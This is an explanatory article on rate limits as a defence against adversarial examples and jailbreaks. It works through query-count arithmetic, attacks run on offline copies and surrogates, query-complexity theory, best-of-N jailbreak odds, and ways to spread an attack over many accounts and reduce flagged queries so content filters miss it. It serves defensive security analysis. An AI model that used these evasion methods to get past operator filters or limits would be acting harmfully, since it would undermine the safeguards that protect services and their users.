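# Rate limiting as a defence against adversarial attacks, and what changes when the attacker has a copy of the model

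## How a rate limit is meant to stop an attack, and what a copy changes

A rate limit caps how many requests one user may send to an online service in a given time. Web companies use rate limits to keep their servers from overloading, and companies that offer AI models online use them too. Security specialists now also recommend them as a way to slow down or expose people who attack a model by trial and error, sending many inputs and learning from the answers. This defence depends on the attacker having nowhere else to try those inputs. An attacker who can run the same model, or a different one that behaves much like it, on a private machine can try them there without any limit.

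### Two attacks and two kinds of access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often by a change people barely notice. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a well-known case in which researchers stopped a program from classifying road signs correctly by putting black and white stickers on them. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give output its operator has tried to prevent. One that NIST cites replaces a forbidden word with a picture of it drawn in keyboard characters, and the chatbot then answers a request that it refuses when the word is written normally.

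How hard it is to find such an input depends on what the attacker can see. With black-box access, the attacker can send queries (each an input and the answer that comes back) but cannot look inside the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and can run any computation on it privately. NIST's definition of white-box attacks also includes knowledge of the training data, with a range of "gray-box" cases between black-box and white-box. For rate limits, the weights are what matter, because anyone who has them can run the model.

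An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate, for every pixel of an image at once, how a small change would shift the model's answer, and then change the image accordingly. An attacker without them has to do much more work, estimating the same thing by sending slightly different images and comparing the confidence scores that come back. If the service returns only a label, the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes. Attacks on language models can similarly use software to search for a string of text that makes the model open its reply with "Sure" instead of a refusal. Without the weights, every step of such a search requires queries, and a rate limit restricts how many the attacker can send.

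### What a rate limit counts

Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, where a token is a short fragment of text. A customer who exceeds any of these limits gets an error message and is told how long to wait. In an example from OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute reaches the request limit by sending 20 requests of 100 tokens each, having used only 2,000 tokens. An attacker therefore reaches the request limit first when trying many short prompts, and a token limit first when trying very long ones.

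Both companies apply these limits to organisations, and OpenAI also applies them to projects. OpenAI says they are "not individual user allowances". Colleagues in the same organisation therefore share one allowance, and a person who manages to register ten organisations gets ten. Anthropic also moves customers to a higher tier automatically as their usage grows. That makes sense for a business that wants good customers to expand, but it is odd for a security measure because a trial-and-error attack also involves heavy use.

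Operators built these caps to protect capacity and limit costs. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide to AI security from a non-profit foundation for software security, says that ordinary rate limiting protects performance, whereas rate limiting against attackers is mainly meant to hinder their experimentation. OWASP recommends counting queries per user, key or session, or by network address or device fingerprint where the operator cannot rely on identity. It also suggests an overall cap across all users, to catch attackers who spread their queries around, but the attacker's traffic then uses up part of everyone else's allowance. OWASP's examples of systems that can hardly tolerate any limit include emergency dispatch, medical triage and real-time fraud detection.

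### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for rate limiting as a defence against these attacks runs as follows.

1. The attack needs many queries.
2. Only the operator's service can answer them.
3. The limit binds the attacker as a person, not merely one account.
4. The operator notices, or acts, before the attack is finished.

If all four hold, the attacker runs out of time. Each of them can fail on its own.

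Some attacks do not need many queries. For planning purposes, OWASP assumes that an attacker needs thousands to fool a model they know nothing about, but only tens for an adversarial patch, a small local change such as a sticker. Prompt attacks on language models may take dozens to hundreds of inputs, and often involve no search because the attacker can reuse standard prompts that already work. NIST gives a lower figure for black-box attacks on classifiers, typically under 1,000 queries with recent techniques. Measured counts vary with the model and the method, and a limit that would stop an attack needing thousands of queries may not stop one needing under 1,000.

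The assumption that each account belongs to a different person fails when one attacker holds many accounts, either by registering them or by stealing other people's credentials. OWASP recommends making accounts harder to create, with identity checks or CAPTCHAs, but a determined attacker may still be able to register many.

A rate limit on its own only delays an attack, so the operator has to use that time to detect it. OWASP recommends logging every breach of a limit and, where warranted, investigating it. An operator can also watch for flagged queries, which the system recognises as forbidden and which may lead to a warning or a ban. Another option is stateful detection, which keeps a record of earlier queries and checks for groups that together resemble an attack, even though each query looks harmless alone.

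A rate limit assumes that attackers can get answers only from the operator's service. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the whole search on another machine, where the limit doesn't apply and the operator can't see the queries it would otherwise flag. An attacker who instead spreads queries across many accounts leaves traces on the operator's servers, and a careful operator may still connect the accounts.

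### The arithmetic

The time an attack takes on the operator's service is

T = Q / (r × n)

where Q is the number of queries the attack must send to the service, r is the number each account may send per minute, and n is the number of accounts.

If a service allows 60 queries a minute, an attack that needs 100,000 queries takes about 28 hours on one account and 17 minutes on 100 accounts. An attack that needs 328 queries, well inside the range NIST gives as typical, takes under six minutes on one account, which is too little time for anyone to investigate. OWASP's worked example is more encouraging, with 10,000 queries taking about 167 hours, or seven days, but much of that is because it assumes a limit of one query a minute. At 60 a minute, the same attack takes less than three hours.

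It helps to turn the formula around. Suppose the operator needs a time D to spot the attack and close the accounts. By then the attacker has been able to send

B = r × n × D

queries. This is the attacker's query budget, the total they can afford before somebody stops them (money can run out first, in which case the budget is smaller). The defence works only if B is less than Q. With a cap of 60 a minute and an operator who reacts within a day, one account gets 86,400 queries. That is just short of 100,000, so the defence holds, and a second account breaks it. To hold off the 328-query attack for a day, the operator would have to allow each customer fewer than one query every four minutes. If the attacker has 100 accounts, the cap has to come down to three queries a day for each of them. Few paying customers would put up with that.

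A per-minute cap only delays an attacker, but a fixed total per account stops that account permanently. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, therefore recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas. An attacker can finish sooner by spreading queries across more accounts, but 100,000 queries cost about the same however many accounts send them, unless the accounts are stolen and someone else pays.

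A copy of the model lowers Q, because the formula counts only queries sent to the operator and the attacker can run nearly all of the search on the copy. The speed of that search depends on how much computing hardware the attacker can get. Hardware for a large model can be expensive, though MITRE points out that attackers may also try to use free cloud services. The attacker then has to send the target only the finished input, and perhaps a few tests beforehand. OWASP says that preparing such an attack takes no queries to the target. Even ten tests on the real service would take only ten minutes at OWASP's strict rate of one a minute, and any limit that honest customers would tolerate would do little to slow an attack that needs so few queries.

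### What counts as a copy

People use the word "copy" for several things that help an attacker in very different ways. In the strict sense, a copy is the same model with the same weights, held by the attacker. The operator may have published the weights, as with open-weight models, or the attacker may have obtained them from a leak or from a device that contains the model. The attacker then has white-box access, and an input that fools the copy will also fool the original, unless randomness added by the service changes the result. MITRE notes that an attacker may check an attack once and then use it against many devices that run the same model.

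However, testing an attack on identical weights does not test it against the whole service. The operator may also put hidden instructions in front of every prompt or run a safety classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks forbidden ones.

A surrogate model extracted from the target is a less close copy. A surrogate is a different model used in the target's place because it behaves similarly. In model extraction, the attacker sends the target many inputs, records the answers, and trains a new model to give the same ones. NIST reports that exact extraction is impossible, but that attackers can build a model that performs about as well at the task, often as a step toward other attacks. *Model Extraction*, a short briefing from the US research institute RAND, rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate and describes stolen models as "training ranges" where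 attackers can look for weaknesses before they attack the original.

A rate limit still gives some protection against extraction, because the attacker has to query the target to build the surrogate. RAND considers extraction relatively easy where there are no access controls or query limits. But the attacker only has to build the surrogate once. Every later attack can use it without querying the target, so a limit that fails to prevent the extraction cannot make up for that failure afterwards.

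The loosest case is an unrelated model for the same task, such as another company's image classifier, or an open-weight language model used to prepare jailbreaks for a closed one. The attacker works out an input on that model and then tries it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. This can work because models trained separately for the same task tend to draw partly overlapping boundaries between answers, so they share some mistakes. How often it works has to be tested. Attacks prepared on an extracted surrogate are also transfer attacks. MITRE grades the use of an off-the-shelf model as a stand-in only as "feasible", but grades the two routes that involve training a stand-in as "demonstrated". That looks cautious compared with NIST, which cites text triggers that carry over from one language model to another and concludes that open-weight models are a feasible route to attacking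 closed systems.

The more closely the copy matches the target model, the more reliable the attack, but less similar models are much easier to get. An attacker can get identical weights only if the operator releases them or loses control of them, while an unrelated model is often free to download.

MITRE also describes a case that belongs near the top of this scale, even though the attacker has no weights. Many applications run on the same hosted model, so an attacker can search for jailbreaks through the model company's own service and then use them on one of those applications. During the search, the attacker is subject to the model company's rate limit but not the application's.

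### Guidance from OWASP, MITRE and NIST

OWASP calls rate limiting a primary control against many attacks through a model's inputs, but says it slows attacks rather than preventing them outright. In its introduction to the whole family of such controls, OWASP says that limits on access and volume, detection, and reduced output all apply "unless the attacker can use a similar or same model to perform the attack". This exception rightly covers monitoring as well as rate limits, because the defender cannot monitor a search that the attacker runs offline.

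MITRE now takes the same view. Its entry on query limits used to be a single line about limiting the number and rate of a user's queries. That older wording survives in *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, a repost by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. In the current entry, revised on 31 July 2026, MITRE tells operators to watch for account rotation and stolen credentials, and warns that limits may not help against attacks that need few requests or that are "performed against an offline model".

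NIST is the least enthusiastic about query limits. On jailbreaks, it writes that restricting the total number of queries "may make attacks more challenging" but can also hinder legitimate use. On extraction, it warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits, and that operators should use such techniques with caution. NIST also calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. That ranking does not hold for a model whose weights anyone can download, as NIST's remarks on open-weight models imply.

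MITRE's catalogue links each countermeasure to the attacks it addresses. It links query limits to attacks that rely on querying the service, including searching for an adversarial example, testing an attack by repeated queries, and training a surrogate on the target's answers, but not to transfer attacks or attacks computed from the weights. For both of these, MITRE lists training the model to resist adversarial inputs, and for attacks computed from the weights it also lists controls on access to the stored model.

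## What theory says about the number of queries an attack needs

How long a rate limit delays an attacker depends mostly on Q, the number of queries the attack has to send. If someone could prove that Q must be large for a given model, its operator could calculate a safe limit in advance. Such proofs exist for a few simple classifiers. Nobody has proved a useful minimum for Q for the kind of model that companies sell, so operators have to rely on the attacks people have tried.

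### The gradient, with and without the weights

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker who wants a barely visible change can move each number only slightly, and has to decide which to raise and which to lower. Attackers can decide this using the gradient, a list of 150,528 slopes that each give the rate at which the model's error grows as one of the numbers goes up. They raise the numbers with a positive slope, lower the rest, and repeat from the new image, trimming the change whenever it gets too big. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, note that a few such steps are often enough.

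An attacker who has the weights can compute all the slopes at once. Software runs the image forward through the network and then works backward from the error to the pixels, using the same calculation developers use in training. One backward pass takes a few times as much computing as an ordinary answer and requires no queries.

Without the weights, the attacker has to measure the slopes. The obvious method is to nudge one number by a small amount δ, send the image, and see how much the error has moved:

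slope k ≈ (L(x + δeₖ) − L(x)) / δ

Here x is the image, L is the model's error, and eₖ is a change to number k alone. Estimating the gradient this way takes one query for the original image and one for each number, or 150,529 in all. At 60 queries a minute, one gradient takes nearly 42 hours, and the attacker needs a new one at every step. Nudging each number both up and down gives a better estimate but takes two queries per number, as *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) points out, for a total of 301,056.

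Attackers don't need this many queries, because a rough estimate of the gradient is enough, so rate limits protect less than the theoretical figure suggests. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 images, set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and chose the rest at random. A single step in that direction made the classifier get more than 60% of the images wrong. About 60% of all the signs were correct, since half of the randomly chosen ones were right by chance, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

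A cheap way to get a bad estimate is to test random directions instead of single pixels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use this formula:

gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ uᵢ × [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]

P is the probability that the service reports for the label the attacker wants, each uᵢ is a random pattern covering the whole image, and σ is a small number that keeps the pattern faint. The attacker adds each pattern to the image, then subtracts it, and compares the two probabilities the service returns. A pattern that raised the probability is included in the average unchanged, and one that lowered it is included with its sign flipped. The random parts mostly cancel, so the average points roughly along the gradient.

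The estimated gradient points only slightly towards the true one. With 50 patterns, which take 100 queries, the match between the two is typically about √(50/150,528), or 0.018, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. But a step in a slightly helpful direction still makes progress, and the attacker can take many steps. The method needed between a thousandth and a hundredth as many queries as earlier pixel-by-pixel attacks.

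The number of queries still depends on the size of the input. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) reports that the remaining error in this kind of search usually shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/q), where d is the number of dimensions and q the number of queries. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many queries, as does keeping the same error on an image with four times as many dimensions. Attackers can search fewer dimensions by designing the change at low resolution and enlarging it. A 32 by 32 colour pattern has 3,072 dimensions, a forty-ninth as many as a 224 by 224 colour image.

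*Prior Convictions* proves that random directions are close to the best an attacker can do if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. In practice, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, and the gradient changes little from one step to the next. The paper uses these regularities to beat that limit by a factor of two to four. Limits of this sort don't hold for an attacker who has a similar model, because that attacker knows much more about the gradient than the proof assumes.

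### A definition that covers every possible attacker

All of this concerns particular attack methods. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries any attacker would need, even with a method nobody has invented yet.

Their setting is a model f that sorts inputs into two classes after learning from m training examples. The attacker may ask q yes-or-no questions of the form "does the model put this input in class 1?", choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers. Then the questions stop, and the attacker has to commit to a perturbation rule p, a recipe that moves any input by at most a distance ε. Write AR(f, p) for the share of inputs that the model gets wrong after the rule has moved them, and AR(f, ε) for the share it would get wrong if someone who knew the model completely chose the worst change for each input. The attack succeeds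 if

AR(f, p) ≥ ½ × AR(f, ε)

If an attacker with full knowledge could spoil 40% of inputs, an attacker with q queries must spoil 20% to succeed. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 99% over the random choice of training examples.

Głuch and Urbanke allow the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the task, the right answers and the learning algorithm. The only things the attacker doesn't know are the training examples and any random choices the algorithm made while learning.

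Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound:

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

κ is the chance of failure that the attacker accepts. The important quantity is s, the largest share of the possible classifiers that any single perturbation rule suits, meaning that the rule would count as a success against them. If the classifiers that could have come out of training are so varied that every rule works on only a few of them, s is small and the attacker has to find out which classifier is on the other end.

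One can get the bound by counting. A plan with q yes-or-no questions can end in at most 2^q ways, and the attacker has one rule ready for each ending. Each rule suits at most a share s of the classifiers, so together they suit at most 2^q × s. For the attack to succeed often enough, that product has to reach 1 − κ. (Głuch and Urbanke start from the same tree of questions and finish with entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but they arrive at the same place.)

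If no rule suits more than one in 2^20 of the possible classifiers (about one in a million), and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure, the attack needs at least log₂(0.99 × 2^20), or about 20, queries. At 60 queries a minute, that guarantees the operator about 20 seconds. Guaranteeing 10,000 queries this way would require showing that no rule suits more than one classifier in 2^10,000, a number with 3,011 digits.

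### Where the proven bounds are large

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke show that, on a toy task, the number of queries needed to attack one grows at least in proportion to m, the number of training examples. The inputs in this task lie on two parallel lines in a plane, and each line is a class. Where the training examples on one line happen to be sparse, the boundary between the classes bulges toward that line, and the model is easy to fool there. Finding the gaps in one stretch doesn't help the attacker find those in another, so the attacker has to explore the lines piece by piece. The result applies to an attacker who must achieve some fixed fraction of the greatest possible damage. The proof may require this fraction to be larger than the half used in the general definition.

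On the same two lines, a classifier that separates the classes with a straight line is very easy to attack. The attacker finds two points on the boundary by binary search and draws the line through them, which completes the attack in a number of queries that doesn't depend on m.

Less has been proved about neural networks. Głuch and Urbanke study quadratic networks, which have one hidden layer that squares its inputs, on a task where the two classes are spheres of different sizes, one inside the other, in d dimensions. They argue that an attack needs at least on the order of d queries. They prove this only for a simplified case, in which the model's errors form a single cap at a random place on the sphere, and conjecture that the real networks are at least as hard to attack. They expect that an attack with on the order of d² queries exists, because about d² numbers describe the network's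 boundary completely.

They also show that more accurate models can have higher bounds:

q ≥ log₂(η / (3Cδ))

Here δ is the ordinary error rate, η is the share of inputs that a fully informed attacker could spoil, and C accounts for the model making more errors on slightly altered inputs than on real ones. In an earlier experiment on the spheres, a quadratic network reached an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet a fully informed attacker could still spoil half the inputs. With C at its most favourable value of 1, the formula guarantees only 64 queries, or about a minute at one query per second.

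### Why practical attacks need so many more

Real attacks on image classifiers have needed far more queries than this. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries per image to make a classifier assign a label of their choice. The tasks differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a good part of the difference comes from what the theorem counts.

The theorem accounts only for information. The attacker in the proof can, in principle, go through every classifier that training might have produced and choose the query that rules out half of them. No real attacker can do that, and most real queries reveal little. For example, each pair of random patterns gives only one faint hint about the gradient. The theorem also gives only a minimum number of queries, which may not be enough for an attack to succeed. Nobody knows how to calculate s for a modern deep network.

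An attack may also need fewer queries than the proof guarantees. The proof assumes a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, but many services return scores. If each answer carried ten bits, the guarantee of 20 queries would fall to two. The definition also requires the attacker to find a rule that works across the whole range of inputs. Somebody who wants to get one particular picture past a filter may need far fewer queries.

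A rate limit therefore depends on known attacks being inefficient, which can change quickly. Early attacks of this type took hundreds of thousands of queries on large images, and within about a year researchers had reduced that to thousands. If an operator sets a cap based on today's best attack, no theorem guarantees that the cap will still be low enough when somebody publishes a better one.

Głuch and Urbanke prove a guarantee for a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier. Against an attacker limited to k queries, the guarantee covers only changes to the input that are smaller than the distance between the classes by a factor of roughly k√d, where d is the number of values in the input. For 1,000 queries and a 224 by 224 colour image, that factor is about 388,000.

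### The attacker who needs no queries

After their definition, Głuch and Urbanke explain why the attacker must not know the training examples. If the attacker knows them and the learning algorithm is deterministic, so that the same examples always produce the same model, the attacker can run the algorithm and get exactly the classifier that the operator is running. Without making any queries, the attacker can then check every input for a change within the allowed distance that leads to a mistake, and write down a rule that does all the damage possible.

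Theorem 1 gives a formal version of the objection to rate limits. If the attacker has a copy of the model, only one classifier is possible, so a single rule suffices and s equals 1. The bound becomes log₂(1 − κ), which is zero or less, so it does not guarantee that the attack needs any queries.

In practice, an attacker could rarely reproduce the model exactly from the training data alone. Developers usually start training from random weights and shuffle the examples, so a second run on the same data gives a similar but not identical model. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to repeat the training.

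The theorem also covers attackers who have partial knowledge of the model. A surrogate model, or knowledge of part of the training data, narrows down which classifiers the operator could be running. If some rule works against one in four of the remaining classifiers, the guaranteed minimum is two queries. Głuch and Urbanke treat black-box and white-box access as the two ends of one scale, and they based their definition on attackers who extract a surrogate and then work only on that. In every case, the attacker's uncertainty about the model is what protects it, and a rate limit only restricts how much of that uncertainty the attacker can remove through queries.

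### A stricter definition

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, instead count queries as a function of n, the number of inputs the attacker is given. The attacker has to return an adversarial example for every input that has one. A "perfect" attacker always succeeds, whichever classifier in a given family is the target. The paper calls an attacker efficient if the number of queries grows only in proportion to n.

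For some families of classifiers, an attack needs only a few queries. Suppose a classifier splits a plane with a straight line, and the allowed changes to an input fill a small diamond around it. If the line crosses the diamond, it cuts off at least one corner, so the attacker needs only five queries, one for the input and one for each corner. If the allowed changes fill a circle instead, no fixed number of test points is enough to be sure, because the line may cut off a sliver that contains none of them.

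Ashtiani and colleagues also show that, for families of classifiers that meet a technical condition, a developer can learn a robust classifier from a modest number of examples if there is a perfect and efficient attacker who queries only points within the allowed changes. So where robust learning takes a great many examples, no such attacker can exist. They suggest that the difficulty of training robust models may therefore matter less in practice, as long as attackers have limited queries.

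This reassurance applies only to attackers who must never miss. The result does not rule out an attacker who finds half the adversarial examples with few queries, and most attackers would be satisfied with one. It also depends on the query limit just as much as Głuch and Urbanke's bounds do, so it gives no reassurance about an attacker who has a copy of the model.

### Language models and the content of an answer

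With language models, too, the cost of an attack depends on how much each answer gives away. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose that the number of queries scales as

N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I

where ε is now the chance of failure that the attacker accepts and I is the information, in bits, that one answer carries about whether the attack is working. Doubling I halves the number of queries. On seven models, attacks that adapted to the answers followed this pattern closely. They needed about a thousand queries when the service returned only text, about a hundred when it also returned the model's numerical scores for each word, and a few dozen when it showed the model's full reasoning. Attacks that merely reworded the request, without learning from the answers, did not follow the pattern.

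Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a proven minimum, but it can exceed the number of queries an attack needs. If the attacker wants to know one yes-or-no fact and a single query reveals it without error, then I is one bit and one query is enough, yet for a failure chance of one in 1,024 the formula gives a minimum of ten. It is better read as a rule of thumb for how the required number of queries changes. This is still useful to an operator, since hiding the scores may slow an adaptive attacker about as much as cutting the rate limit to a tenth.

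### Trying again and again

The crudest attack involves no learning at all. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that meets a refusal now may get an answer later, and an attacker can just keep sending it, with or without small variations. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

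If each try has a 0.1% chance of success (p = 0.1%), the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 and would look safe in a small test. The chance that at least one try succeeds is 9.5% over 100 tries and 63% over 1,000. At 60 queries a minute, 1,000 tries take 17 minutes.

Banning accounts helps more here than slowing them down. If the operator recognises every failed try and closes an account after ten, each account has about a 1% chance of success. But an attacker with 100 accounts still gets 1,000 tries, and so a 63% chance of success.

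A copy helps this attacker too. The attacker can run each prompt on the copy hundreds of times, measure its success rate p, and send the service only the best one. Repeated runs are needed because a prompt that worked once may only have been lucky. If the best prompt works half the time, at least one of ten tries will succeed with a probability of 99.9%, provided the service has no filter that the copy lacks.

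The formula treats every request as equally hard, and that makes the attacker look too strong. Imagine that half of all forbidden requests succeed 0.2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries the attacker has got answers to 43% of the requests instead of 63%, and can never get beyond half. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let p vary from request to request and find that average success then follows

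1 − c × n^(−α)

where c and α depend on the model, the attack and the way of judging success. Under the simple formula with p at 0.1%, every further 693 tries halve the share of requests that still hold out. With α at 0.4, a value that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, each halving takes about 4.7 times as many further tries as the attacker has already made. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact curve, arguing that α drifts upward as the tries mount, but agrees that mixing easy and hard requests slows the growth. Results in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) show how large the effect can be: against one hardened model, success rose from 40.7% at 1,200 tries to only 58.0% at 7,200, where equal and independent tries would have given about 96%.

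The tries may not be independent either. In Biroli's model, each rewording of a request has its own odds of success, which all answers to it share, so asking for more answers to a bad rewording gains little. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a hundred tries used the same prompt on a model with its deliberate randomness switched off, and differed only through small irregularities in the server's processing. Raising 1 − p to the hundredth power makes no sense there. The value of p also depends on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests and counted 100% success with a check that only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% with a stricter judge that evaluated the answers.

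Adaptive attackers, by contrast, need fewer queries than the formula predicts, because they use each refusal to improve the next prompt and so p rises as they go. A limit that looks safe against blind repetition may be far too high to stop them. Biroli's model explicitly excludes adaptive attackers.

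## Experiments on image classifiers: query counts, flagged queries and detection of related queries

Researchers have measured Q mostly on image classifiers. Early experiments generally counted all queries, while later ones examined which queries get an attacker flagged. Meanwhile, researchers tried to build defences that detect an attack by the similarity of its queries.

### How the counts fell

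A service is hardest to attack when it returns only a label, with no confidence score. The Boundary Attack, from 2017, was the first method to succeed against such a service. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it in small random steps towards the picture the attacker wants to use, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the original version needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later attacks needed ten to a thousand times fewer.

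They also compared several attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, using photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Any wrong label counted as a success. They recorded the median number of queries an attack took to bring its changes down to a set size, measured in two ways. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. The limit was 10, or about 2.6% of the brightness range per number if the attacker spreads the change evenly. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number, and there the limit was 8/255, or about 3.1% of the range.

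| Attack | Limit on the change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

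A flagged query here is one to which the classifier gave the label the attacker was trying to escape.

RayS is the 328-query attack that takes under six minutes at 60 queries a minute. It needs so few queries because it doesn't estimate the gradient. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, some up and some down, and searches only for the right pattern of ups and downs. At each step it reverses the pattern inside one rectangle and uses one query to check whether the label is still wrong with a change of the current size. RayS makes further queries only if the label is still wrong, to find out how much smaller the change can now be.

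These counts depend heavily on what the researcher requires of the attack. The Boundary Attack needs 4,555 queries in the table and more than 100,000 in its original form, and much of that gap probably comes from the table's easier target. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) required the attacker to produce one particular wrong label, used a larger ImageNet network and set a different limit on the change. The median was 69,509 queries for the Boundary Attack and 12,625 for HopSkipJump, compared with 1,752 for HopSkipJump in another paper.

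Even the attacks that need the most queries would have been cheap to run on a commercial service, and its rate limit would have delayed them by less than a day. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that in 2019 Google's image-recognition service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries and let each user send 1,800 a minute. At that price and rate, a million queries would have cost $1,500 and taken a little over nine hours. The Boundary Attack's original 100,000 queries would have cost $150 and taken under an hour, and RayS would have cost 49 cents and taken 11 seconds.

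More recent attacks find smaller perturbations with the same number of queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, tested HopSkipJump and a newer attack called CGBA on an ImageNet classifier with a budget that works out at roughly 6,700 queries. HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 2.24 and CGBA reached 1.21, both far below the limit of 10 in the table.

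Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improve the starting point instead. RayS begins by brightening every pixel equally, and on ResNet-50 the median image needs a change of 0.533, more than half the brightness range, before its label flips. Liu and colleagues build a starting pattern from the image itself by measuring how much its coarse and fine detail varies, which takes no queries. With that pattern, the median change needed is 0.069. To reach 8/255 (0.031), the attacker then has to shrink the change by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 17 for RayS. The method is designed for attackers limited to fewer than 100 queries. Even at OWASP's strict rate of one query a minute, 100 queries take an hour and 40 minutes.

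In one respect, laboratory query counts make attacks look easier than they are against a real service. A real service accepts images in which each pixel value has 256 possible levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, and many published attacks rely on much finer adjustments. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images, it needed 225 queries for the median image, but only to reach a change of 32/255, four times the laboratory limit. People could see the change, but the pictures were still recognisable, and someone trying to get one past a filter may not mind some visible noise.

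### What a flagged query costs

Total queries are the right thing to count if each one costs the attacker the same. On a service that filters forbidden content they don't. Someone who uploads a thousand holiday photographs attracts no attention, while someone who uploads ten pornographic ones may lose the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

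where c₀ is the basic cost of any query, such as the fee or the waiting time, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. What counts is the classifier's verdict, whatever the picture really shows. A puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography is a flagged query, and a successful adversarial example by definition isn't one.

Suppose a platform allows 2,400 uploads a day and closes an account at its seventh flagged upload. A RayS attack takes 328 queries, so under the daily limit alone the attacker finishes on one account in one day. With the ban, each account closes after about nine uploads, because roughly three in four are flagged. The attack makes 244 flagged queries, so the attacker needs 35 accounts. HopSkipJump makes 953 flagged queries and needs 137 accounts, and OPT needs 711 accounts.

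At 0.15 cents per query, the price on Google's service, and an assumed $2 per new account, each flag costs a seventh of an account, or about 29 cents. The RayS attack therefore costs 49 cents for queries and about $70 for flags. Doubling the query price would add 49 cents, while halving the number of flags allowed would add about $70.

If flags never expire, they also work like a fixed quota, so waiting doesn't help the attacker. The attacker's total budget of flags is the number of accounts times the number of flags allowed on each.

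Real policies are more lenient than this example. Meta's rules, as Debenedetti and colleagues quote them, stopped a user from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and closed the account after further violations. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guess means five to ten. From these policies they estimate that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. That figure is an educated guess, since platforms don't publish how their filters work, but a flagged query is almost certainly worse for the attacker than an ordinary one.

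The approach works only if some class is forbidden. A service that classifies dog breeds has nothing to flag. A company that sells a pornography detector to other businesses can't treat pornographic images as suspicious, because its customers routinely send them. The commercial detector in the experiment was of this kind, and charged the same for every query whatever the result. If a social network rents such a detector, an attacker can use the route that MITRE describes for shared models and search for adversarial images on the vendor's own service without penalty.

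### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

Attackers can adapt to this pricing, because much of an attack consists of finding the point on a line between two images where the label changes. Say the line has 1,000 possible positions. The quickest method is to test the middle, discard half and repeat, which takes ten queries, about five of them flagged. An attacker who wants to avoid flags can instead start at the harmless end and move one position at a time until the filter reacts. That takes up to 1,000 queries but only one flag. A compromise is to advance in strides of about 32 positions until the first flag, go back one stride, and then take single steps, for about 63 queries and two flags. (The eggs in the paper's title come from an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break.)

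How well this works depends on the attack, and it works well for RayS. Debenedetti and colleagues cut its flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4, to about 103 on ImageNet, while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. A version that used strides and stopped each search early had 1.77 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones. On the commercial detector, flagged queries fell from 172 to 79 while the total rose from 225 to 311. At seven flags per account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

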